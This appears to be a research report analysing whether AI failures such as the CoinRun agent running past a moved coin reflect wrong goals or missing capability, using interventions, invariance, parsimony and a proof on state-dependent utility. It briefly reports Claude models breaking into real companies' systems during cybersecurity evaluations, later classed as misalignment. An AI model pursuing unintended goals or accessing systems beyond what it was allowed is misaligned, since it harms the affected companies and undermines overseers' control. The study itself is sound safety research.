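# Intervention, invariance and parsimony as tests of whether an AI system failed through a wrong goal or a lack of capability

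## One failure, two descriptions

Machine-learning systems often do badly in situations unlike the ones they trained on. AI safety researchers sort these failures into two kinds. In capability misgeneralization, the system's skills, perception or knowledge stop working in the new situation. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Two 2022 papers defined goal misgeneralization, and researchers still use the term in much the same sense. Brown and Young (2026), for example, apply it in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* to an agent that "behaves competently, but toward the wrong objective".

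An observer can often describe a single failure as either a wrong goal or a lack of capability. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, surveyed the literature, interviewed six AI researchers, and concluded that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart. One of the six, Victoria Krakovna, who co-authored one of the defining papers, said that current examples show behaviour generalizing in an unintended but coherent way, and that "we call it goal misgeneralization maybe more as a shorthand".

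### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. The policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. Here it was a neural network that took images of the game as input.

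The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the attempt, and no reward for anything else. The game generates many different levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few routes and has to learn to jump and dodge in general. In every training level, however, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random reachable spot. This created a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it now meets. The agent still coped with the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, so it earned little reward. The researchers concluded that it had learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin, two rules that had led to the same behavior throughout training.

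Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the result with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten training runs. Their agent earned almost exactly as much on levels with an invisible coin as on levels with a visible one, so apparently it collected coins only when it happened to run into them. The agents of Langosco and colleagues responded slightly more to the coin, since they missed it less often than a policy that couldn't detect it would have. But nobody disputes the main finding, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain goal misgeneralization.

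### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the designers trained for the "intended objective", and the reward that the agent appears to pursue its "behavioral objective". Goal misgeneralization occurs, on their definition, when the agent earns low reward after a distribution shift because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize some other reward. So there are two conditions: low reward and goal-directed behaviour. (Their formal version checks for goal-directedness by asking whether a model of goal-seeking agents predicts the agent's path better than a model of goalless mechanisms does.)

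Nothing in this definition asks whether the agent could have done the intended task. Shah and colleagues add that requirement. For them, goal misgeneralization occurs when three things hold in the new setting:

- the system is capable of what the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Behaviour is "consistent with" a goal if an observer can view it as pursuing that goal well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire anything, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. If the system cannot do the intended task, Shah and colleagues classify the failure as one of capability.

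The distinction between the two kinds of failure then depends on what "capable" means. They propose that a system is capable of a task in a given setting if someone can tune it to perform the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording a language model's prompt or training a system a little further on a small amount of data. They stress that this definition is provisional.

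Both groups also give cases of capability failure that seem indisputable. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent faithfully followed the new bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward.

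Langosco and colleagues describe a parallel case in a small grid world, where a policy that has only memorized one route gets stuck when it starts from a different square. In the slides of their conference talk, they compare the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin with one whose observations they corrupted by changing the image contrast. They say the second agent fails through lack of capability.

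These contrasts are less helpful than they look. Flipping or recolouring the whole image damages everything the agent sees, so all its skills fail together and the incompetence is obvious. But an agent might see platforms and enemies well and only fail to recognise a coin in an unusual place. It would look competent because it would still jump and dodge as skilfully as before, but that skill is not evidence that it can recognise a displaced coin.

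The "quickly tuned" test does not fully settle whether a failure came from a wrong goal or a lack of capability. Suppose the failed CoinRun agent gets a little extra training on levels with displaced coins and soon collects them. By Shah and colleagues' definition, it was capable all along, so its original failure was goal misgeneralization. But the extra training might have given the agent a new goal, or it might have taught the agent what a coin looks like away from the wall, and the speed of the improvement does not show which.

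If the tuning takes as long as training a new agent would, the two definitions classify the failure differently. Shah and colleagues would have to call it a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues could still call it goal misgeneralization, because the agent still earns little reward and still heads purposefully for the end of the level.

Evidence on this point is indirect. Both groups trained agents from scratch on levels where the coin was sometimes out of place, and these agents learned to collect it. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels brought a large improvement. So networks of this kind can learn the task, but these experiments do not show whether an agent that has already learned to run right could learn it quickly.

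### The redescription

Here are the two descriptions of the CoinRun agent, stated exactly.

Under one description, the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level, and it perceives the level accurately, including the coin. An agent that fits this description is an *end-seeker*.

Under the other description, the agent wants the coin but either fails to recognise it in its new place or believes it is at the end, regardless of what is on the screen. This report calls such an agent a *coin-seeker*.

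Each description is a goal-belief pair, which is a goal and a set of beliefs (including what the agent perceives) that together predict what the agent does. A redescription restates a wrong-goal failure as a capability failure, or the reverse, by changing the goal and adjusting the beliefs or abilities to compensate.

Both pairs predict the whole observed run. The end-seeker goes right because the end is there, and the coin-seeker goes right because it expects the coin there. Both dodge enemies, since dying would defeat either goal. When the displaced coin comes within reach, the end-seeker passes it because the coin is worth nothing to it, while the coin-seeker passes it because it does not recognize it as a coin or is already sure that the coin is somewhere else. Both arrive at the right-hand wall.

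If the agent finds no coin at the wall and doesn't turn back to search, that still doesn't separate the two descriptions. A coin-seeker would search only if it had some idea that coins can lie elsewhere, and no training level gave it any reason to think so.

Making the coin invisible does not distinguish the two descriptions either. It shows that seeing a coin makes almost no difference to what the agent does. This would be true of an agent that seeks the end of the level, and also of one that seeks coins but cannot recognise a coin in the middle of a level. The coin seems to have slightly attracted the agents of Langosco and colleagues, but either a weak interest in coins or occasional recognition of them could explain that.

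Langosco and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the agent seeks the coin but fails to recognise it. In introducing the example, they write that the agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", and they go on to call the result goal misgeneralization. This may be consistent with their view that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Recognising a coin could count as part of understanding what is rewarded, in which case failing to recognise one is a defect in the goal. One may draw the line there, but an agent that would go for the coin if it recognised it still differs from an agent that would run past a coin it recognised, and calling both cases goal misgeneralization doesn't distinguish them.

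The ambiguity also arises outside video games. Shah and colleagues cite a program for classifying photographs of skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. They suggest this can be interpreted as goal misgeneralization, since the designers wanted the program to detect tumours and it learned to detect rulers instead. Hadshar uses the same program to show how a wrong goal can also cause capability failure, because a system that has learned to rely on rulers will be bad at predicting malignancy in more varied pictures. The program's mistakes are consistent with both a wrong goal and a lack of capability.

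A more recent way of sorting failures has the same problem. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance, the tendency to go wrong in different ways. It treats errors that are mostly bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. This measure is useful and would identify an agent that behaves at random. But a coin-seeker with a fixed blind spot also goes wrong in the same way each time, so its errors would be nearly all bias, like those of an end-seeker.

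### Why it matters which description is right

Even when both descriptions predict the behaviour, the choice between them matters because a change that reduces one kind of failure could worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that chooses its actions by planning. The agent has a transition model, which predicts what state of the world will follow from an action, and a reward model, which estimates how good that state would be. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

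For a version of the CoinRun agent that worked by planning, the effect of a better model of the game would depend on the agent's goal. A coin-seeker with mistaken beliefs about where coins lie would then go to the coin. An end-seeker would get past the coin and to the wall more reliably than before. Someone who picked the wrong description would choose the wrong repair, and might do harm with it.

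One could inspect the planning agent's transition model and reward model separately. The real CoinRun agent does not plan with such models, and no part of its network is set aside for beliefs or for goals. An observer has to infer its beliefs and goals from what it does, or from signs inside the network that themselves need interpreting.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how bad they can get. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. For example, the sphere-visiting agent would usually have scored about 0 or 1 by acting at random, but it earned a large negative score by competently following the wrong bot.

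Developers of current language models have to choose between the same two descriptions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) said that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems largely because they falsely believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and classed the same behaviour as misalignment.

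### Three criteria and two questions

Researchers have proposed three criteria for choosing between such descriptions. Intervention means changing the environment, the agent's information or its internals, and keeping the description that correctly predicts what the agent does next. Invariance means accepting a goal only if the same goal accounts for the agent's behaviour across a stated set of environments. Parsimony means preferring the goal-belief pair with the shortest description among those that fit the behaviour.

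Whether these criteria agree is still open at this point. The goal that survives a change of environment may not be the one with the shortest description, and if the criteria can favour different descriptions of one agent, somebody has to decide which to trust. It is also open whether the criteria remove observer relativity, the dependence of the verdict on choices made by the person classifying as well as on facts about the system, or only reduce the number of descriptions left to choose from. Someone has to choose which changes to try, which environments to include and which language to measure descriptions in.

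## Moving the coin, the wall and the end of the level

The most direct way to choose between an end-seeker and a coin-seeker is to change the game and watch what the agent does. This is an intervention on the environment, and it helps only if the rival goal-belief pairs predict different behaviour in the changed game. In terms of probability, what the observer sees shifts the odds between pair A and pair B by the ratio

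P(behaviour | pair A, change) / P(behaviour | pair B, change).

If both pairs give the behaviour the same probability, the ratio is 1, and repeating the test does not change the odds. This was true of the original CoinRun test, because agents seeking the end of the level and agents seeking the coin both run past a displaced coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea for goals alone. It compares the intended goal with a proxy goal that leads to similar behaviour in training. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is "distinguishing" if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible score on the intended goal by more than a set amount.

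By this definition, a level where the coin has been moved distinguishes "get the coin" from "reach the end". But the definition compares policies that pursue each goal perfectly, and in the main version of the theory the policy observes the whole level. A coin-seeker that can't recognise a moved coin doesn't pursue coins perfectly. So a level can distinguish two goals without distinguishing two pairs of goal and belief.

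### Four hypotheses and five changes

Each description of the CoinRun agent covers two possibilities. An end-seeker might want to keep going right, or it might want to reach the wall that closes the level. A coin-seeker might overlook a displaced coin, or it might be wrongly convinced that the coin is at the end. The table gives each possibility its own column and shows what that kind of agent should do when someone changes the game. In the last two rows, there is no coin near the wall.

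| Change | Wants the right | Wants the end wall | Wants the coin, does not recognise it away from the wall | Wants the coin, believes it is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved to mid-level | Runs past it to the end | Runs past it to the end | Runs past it to the end | Runs past it to the end |
| Moved coin made conspicuous | Runs past it | Runs past it | Goes to it, if the change makes it recognisable | Runs past it |
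| Coin removed | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| End wall made permeable | Goes through and keeps going right | Stays at the wall or comes back | Stays if it expects coins beside the wall; goes through if it expects them further right | Same as the column to the left |
| End wall relocated to the left of the start | Runs right, away from the wall | Goes left to the wall | Goes left if it expects coins beside the wall; right if it expects them further right | Same as the column to the left |

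Moving the coin and removing it are no help, because all four agents do the same thing. (A coin-seeker that sees no coin still needs somewhere to look, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.)

Moving the wall or making it permeable distinguishes an agent that wants to go right from one that wants to reach the wall. It is a much weaker test of whether the agent wants the coin, because "the coin is at the end" can mean that the coin is next to the wall or that it is as far right as the agent can go, and both were true in every training level. If the agent passes through the wall, an observer can still call it a coin-seeker by supposing that it believes coins lie further right.

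An agent that wants the coin and is convinced that it always lies further right will behave like an agent that wants to go right in every row of the table. Rearranging the level can't distinguish them while that belief stays fixed. Making the coin conspicuous could distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that wants to reach the end of the level, but only if the first agent is failing because it doesn't recognize the coin.

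### Through the wall

Langosco and colleagues ran the permeable-wall test because they saw "move to the wall" as a rival to their hypothesis, "move right". The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. They reasoned that an agent whose goal was the wall would have stayed beside it or come back.

This is good evidence that the wall was not the goal, but it doesn't strictly rule out that the agent was aiming for the wall and overshot for lack of skill. In training, the attempt ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it never had to practise stopping there or turning round. Still, that would be a strange lack of skill in an agent that can time its jumps over moving enemies, and I doubt anyone would defend this explanation.

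The agent's network had two outputs: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The training algorithm used the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the agent did not use them to choose moves. Langosco and colleagues averaged these estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

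They concluded that the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to go right. But a critic estimates future reward, so its estimate depends on both what it treats as rewarding and what it expects to happen. A high estimate beside the wall could mean that the critic treated the wall itself as rewarding, or that it expected a coin there, as there had been in every training level. A coin elsewhere did not raise the estimate, so the critic either did not recognise the coin or did not connect it with reward, but the averages don't show which.

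### How much the coin mattered

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To tell whether the agent responds to the coin at all, one has to know how often that happens. Three groups estimated that rate in different ways.

The two earlier estimates differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, while Shah and colleagues' agent did about equally well whether the coin was visible or invisible.

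Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a third agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that just moved right, with random jumps. They think the gap could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer will run into more coins.

Of the three tests, the one by Shah and colleagues best isolates the coin's effect, because it changes only whether the coin is visible. The random mover differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in any attraction to coins. Still, separately trained agents can differ, so one group's agents may have been slightly attracted to coins and another's not at all.

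If the attraction was real, it would help to know where the agents picked up the extra coins, which an overall rate doesn't show. An agent with a weak interest in coins should collect them where the detour is short, while one that wants coins but recognises them only in familiar surroundings should collect them where the scenery looks like the end of a level.

The agent's behavior after it reaches the wall is also informative. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible on the screen behind it. In videos that Shah and colleagues chose to illustrate the failure, the agent goes to the end of the level and the attempt eventually runs out of time.

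This is a problem for the hypothesis that the agent believes the coin is at the end, because by then the agent has reached the end and there is no coin there. Langosco and colleagues' agent had no memory, so it arguably could not learn from the coin's absence, but Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory and failed in the same way. To maintain that this second agent is seeking the coin, an observer has to ascribe to it a belief that persists even after it reaches the end and finds no coin.

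Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, draw a firmer conclusion from the moved coin. On their account, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. With a coin directly in front of it, they write, the CoinRun agent still carries on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. (They attribute this placement to Langosco and colleagues, whose paper reports only random placement.)

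However, a coin in front of the agent is guaranteed only from the observer's point of view. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with what the agent intends from its own point of view if the agent is "robustly optimal", which means that it responds to every change in the way that best serves its goal. A coin-seeker that overlooks a coin directly in front of it is not robustly optimal, so the proof doesn't cover the case in dispute.

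### Whether the agent recognised what it passed

Some evidence about recognition comes from inside the networks. In an early write-up of the CoinRun experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) examined a network that other researchers had trained and analysed on ordinary levels. On those levels, one feature of the network (a pattern in its internal activity) seemed to detect coins, and the coin seemed to raise the critic's estimate. When the coin was displaced, it generally no longer raised the estimate. Several features now responded to coins, but only together with things like saws or coloured ground.

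They call these results somewhat inconclusive, but the results suggest that the network's detection of coins depended on the surroundings, as one would expect if the agent had trouble recognising a displaced coin.

Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original analysis, commented on the post that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to get to the end of the level. Hilton also pointed out that the coin could lose its influence on the critic either because the network's lower layers respond to it less or because the upper layers give that response less weight. He thought both were probably happening and suggested checking. A weaker response in the lower layers looks like a failure of recognition, while a lower weight in the upper layers looks more like a difference in goal.

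Evidence from a related experiment leans towards a difference in goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent often went to the top right-hand corner instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that the activity of eleven channels about halfway through one such agent's network tracked the position of the cheese.

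To check that these channels mattered, they replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at a fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the network encoded the cheese's location and used it, yet the agent sometimes went to the corner.

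That counts against the idea that the agent simply cannot see the cheese when it has been moved. However, the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearby, so its goal may depend on the situation, or the signal from distant cheese may be too weak to steer it.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze test that set colour against shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). It seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

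*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a problem with this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many trials the agent had no visible red line to choose, so the 89% partly reflects whether the agent could see the line.

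They then built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way the agent receives colour. The image arrives as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would detect a yellow gem or a green line, but would have trouble with a red line. One could say that such an agent wants yellow things. One could equally say that it wants the line and can't see it in red, which is the CoinRun ambiguity over again. (Channel preference does not explain everything. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's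 choice between red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in its choice between gem and line.)

### The conspicuous coin

Making the displaced coin conspicuous is the only change in the table that targets recognition. No one appears to have published results from this test on CoinRun, so it has to be treated as a thought experiment.

Making the displaced coin much brighter would not reliably show whether the agent had wanted it all along. If the agent now goes to the coin, it may not have been overlooking something it wanted. It could also still run past a coin that it wants.

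If the agent runs past a brighter coin, it may still have failed to recognise it. The agent has only seen ordinary coins next to a wall, so a brighter coin is a new input, and the network may be less likely to recognise a coin that stands out more to a human. Some of the maze agents apparently had trouble detecting a red line in plain view, and Langosco and colleagues chose a change in image contrast as their example of a capability failure.

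If the agent goes to the coin, it may be responding to the coin's brightness. An agent whose goal is to go right could have an unrelated response to bright patches that diverts it, and the experimenter would have no reason to think it was responding to coins as such.

As a control for this second problem, the experimenter could brighten a crate by the same amount and see whether the agent approaches that too. If it approaches only the coin, recognition is the better explanation.

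It's harder to check that the agent still recognises the brightened coin as a coin. Brightening a coin in its usual place at the end of the level wouldn't test this, because the agent would run there and collect it whether or not it recognised it. The experimenter would have to look at the network's internal responses instead.

A better test might leave the coin unchanged and move some of its usual surroundings with it. For example, the experimenter could put a coin and a piece of end wall on a ledge away from the direct route in some levels, and only the piece of wall there in others. An agent whose goal is the coin, but which recognises it only beside a wall, should make the detour for the coin and wall together but not for the wall alone. An agent whose goal is the wall should make the detour in both cases, and one whose goal is to move right should make it in neither. However, an agent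 that never made the detour might still have the coin as its goal and need more of the usual scenery to recognise it.

### Retraining with displaced coins

The closest published experiment on conspicuousness varied it during training rather than testing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rewarded a maze agent for reaching cheese, which in most training levels lay on a dish. They varied how many channels of the agent's input showed the dish's position. With one channel, ordinary training was fairly likely to produce an agent that went for the cheese even when the cheese and dish were apart. Adding channels made training significantly more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish. So making something conspicuous during training can change which goal an agent acquires.

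Training on displaced coins raises a similar problem. Langosco and colleagues found that displacing the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly improved their agents' coin-seeking. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

Some other games needed more levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were of this kind. In the game with the dish, about 1% was enough.

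The 2% result came from new agents, and the displaced coins changed what training rewarded, so it doesn't show that the original agent was almost a coin-seeker already. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere if few enough levels are distinguishing. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. This policy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. With a larger share of distinguishing levels, pursuing the proxy can lower the average score too much for training to settle on it.

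An agent that chases coins after such training may therefore have learned that goal during the training. Training the original agent a little more, as the "quickly tuned" definition of capability suggests, has the same drawback. To find out what goal the original agent had, an experimenter has to keep its weights fixed and change what it sees or believes.

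## Changing what the agent believes

An agent may go right because it wants to go right, or because it wants the coin and believes the coin is always further right. To tell which, an experimenter has to change that belief. Once the agent expects the coin elsewhere, it should stop going right if it wants the coin, but carry on if it wants to reach the end of the level.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

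*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe.

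Their smallest example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utilities are:

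- choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should choose right. If someone changes q to 0.1 and the mouse knows it, the two numbers swap and it should choose left. It should also choose left if q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, because it will then probably slip to the right, where the cheese probably is. If the mouse made this second switch, it would be hard to say that it simply likes heading right.

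The same method can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that cared about its position only for the sake of cheese would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, while one that liked the right-hand square for itself would keep adjusting. The equivalent test in CoinRun would be to get the agent to understand that the end of the level no longer has anything to do with coins, and see whether it still tries to get there.

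The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model omits what an agent really values, their procedure will label the immediate causes of that thing as what the agent values. For example, if the model left out the cheese, the mouse would appear to value being in a particular square.

### Changes the agent can and cannot learn about

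All of this requires the mouse to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish "pre-policy" interventions, which the experimenter makes before the agent selects its policy, from "post-policy" interventions, which come afterwards. The agent can take a pre-policy change into account, but after a post-policy change it is stuck with a policy that may no longer make sense.

Suppose the mouse plays the same game many times and can learn only from earlier rounds. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse can learn to go left. But if the mouse has already learned to go right and the experimenter then moves the cheese to the left for a single round, the mouse will still go right, however much it wants cheese.

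Moving the coin in CoinRun was a post-policy change because it happened after training had ended. The agent kept running right, but that alone does not show that it had no interest in the coin. The mouse would also keep running the same way in that single round, even though it wants the cheese.

A policy with frozen weights generally doesn't meet this definition of an agent. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat attached to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat keeps working as before, which now makes the room colder. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Likewise, a frozen policy usually won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but the training process meets the definition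 because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

In CoinRun, training with some coins out of place produced agents that collected them, so by this test the training process pursues the coin, which nobody doubted. The test can't settle the dispute over the trained policy's goal, because a policy with frozen weights would fail it whether it sought the coin or the end of the level.

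A frozen policy can still adapt in a limited way if it learned during training to adjust to what it observes. A network with memory might detect a change over several attempts, and a language model can get a description of one from its prompt. For systems like these, the test could provide evidence about the policy itself.

The proof that the procedure correctly identifies agents and what they value assumes that every agent responds to every change in the way that best serves its goal. This assumption excludes failures caused by a lack of capability. A mouse that wanted cheese but couldn't work out how a change in the ice affected its choice would violate the assumption, and an experimenter who saw it fail to adapt could not tell whether it was indifferent to the cheese or confused about the ice.

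### Why more evidence may not help

An evidence-adding intervention gives the agent more evidence, such as evidence that the coin is not where it expects, and leaves it to update its own beliefs. Such an intervention can fail to separate a difference in goals from a difference in beliefs, even if the agent understands what it observes and updates its beliefs correctly.

Suppose the coin is either at the right-hand end or in the middle of the level, and the agent has time to check only one place. Agent A values the coin at 1 wherever it is and believes with probability 0.9 that it is at the end. Agent B gives the end a probability of only 0.5, but values a coin there at 1.8 and a coin in the middle at 0.2. If the coin is in the middle, both agents go the wrong way, A because of a mistaken belief and B mostly because of what it values.

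For A, going right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going to the middle is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For B, going right is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and going to the middle is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The two agents put the same value on each option.

Now both see a clue that is 36 times as likely to appear when the coin is in the middle as when it is at the end. A's odds on the end were 9 to 1 and become 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. B's odds were even and become 1 to 36, a probability of 1/37. Their beliefs still differ, but both agents prefer the middle by 4 to 1, since A values the middle at 0.8 and the end at 0.2, while B values them at 7.2/37 and 1.8/37.

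The numbers are an instance of a general result. Write P(s) for the probability that an agent gives to state s (here, a position of the coin) and u(a, s) for the utility of taking option a in that state. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(s)u(a, s) over all the states. Now take any other beliefs Q that give some probability to every state that P does, and pair them with the utilities

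u′(a, s) = P(s)u(a, s) / Q(s).

In the expected utility, Q(s) cancels:

Σ Q(s)u′(a, s) = Σ P(s)u(a, s).

So both pairs give every option the same value and lead to the same choices. Next, let both agents see evidence E, and suppose they agree on how likely E would be in each state. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by that likelihood and then divides by the overall probability of the evidence, so

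Σ Q(s|E)u′(a, s) = [P(E) / Q(E)] × Σ P(s|E)u(a, s).

The fraction in front is positive and the same for every option, so it cannot change which option ranks first. More evidence of the same sort changes only the fraction, because it multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, and the utilities already make up for the difference in their starting odds.

### The same problem in economics

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of state-dependent utility. They usually try to infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, which works only if a prize is worth the same to the person however the bet turns out.

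*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may well value money more if he is healthy enough to enjoy it with her. If she would value it twice as much, the same indifference implies a chance of about 82%, and we can't tell from her insurance choices which of the two she believes.

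Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability relies on the assumption of constant value. He conceded the point in a letter to Robert Aumann, writing that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Tsakas notes that one can live with it if the aim is only to predict more choices of the same kind, because all the matching pairs make the same predictions. The problem matters when someone wants to use the beliefs for something else, such as deciding whether an agent failed through a wrong goal.

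Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) proves a more general version of the result about updating. After any observation, the rescaled beliefs and utilities still rank the options as the originals do, unless the agent's actions change how probable the states are.

### Setting the belief

Now suppose the experimenter can use a belief-setting intervention, which gives both agents the same belief, whatever they believed before. If both now give the end a probability of 0.3, A values going right at 0.3 and going to the middle at 0.7, so it goes to the middle. B values going right at 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 and going to the middle at 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it goes right. The intervention therefore distinguishes the two agents, which no amount of evidence about this coin could do.

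| Situation | A's probability for the end | A's values (end, middle) | B's probability for the end | B's values (end, middle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| After the same clue | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1/37 | 0.049, 0.195 |
| Both beliefs set to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54, 0.14 |
| Both certain of the middle | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0.2 |

The experimenter can make A and B act differently only by setting the probability they assign to the coin being at the end between 0.1 and 0.5. A stops going right when this probability drops below 0.5, but B keeps going right until it drops below 0.1. If both agents are certain that the coin is at the end, both go right. If both are certain that it is in the middle, both go there, since even B would rather have a coin worth 0.2 than nothing.

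This is awkward, because the simplest way to set a belief is to make the agent certain of where the coin is. That would still be a good test for the extreme cases in the earlier sections. An end-seeker will go right even if it is certain that the coin is in the middle, because what it wants is at the end of the level. A coin-seeker that started out certain that the coin was at the end will go to the middle once its belief is set to the middle. Evidence could not have changed that belief, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of zero at zero. But an agent with mixed values, like B, would pass for a pure coin-seeker. To detect it, an experimenter has to set intermediate beliefs and find the point at which the agent switches.

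### Ways of doing without it

Some kinds of evidence do separate A from B. Suppose both play thousands of levels, and the coin is at the end in 30% of them. Unless one of them started with a belief that no evidence could change, both will come to expect the coin at the end about 30% of the time, and A will then go to the middle while B goes right. The derivation above concerned evidence about where one particular coin is. Evidence about how often coins are at the end can bring different starting beliefs to the same number, which has the same effect as setting those beliefs directly. The ambiguity returns if the value of a coin to the agent depends on how often coins turn up in that place, but that would be a very odd goal.

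Kenton and colleagues rely on this kind of learning to make the mouse aware of a change. It is less useful for the CoinRun agent, which can't learn from one level to the next while its weights are frozen. If the experimenter lets the weights change, the agent's goal may change too.

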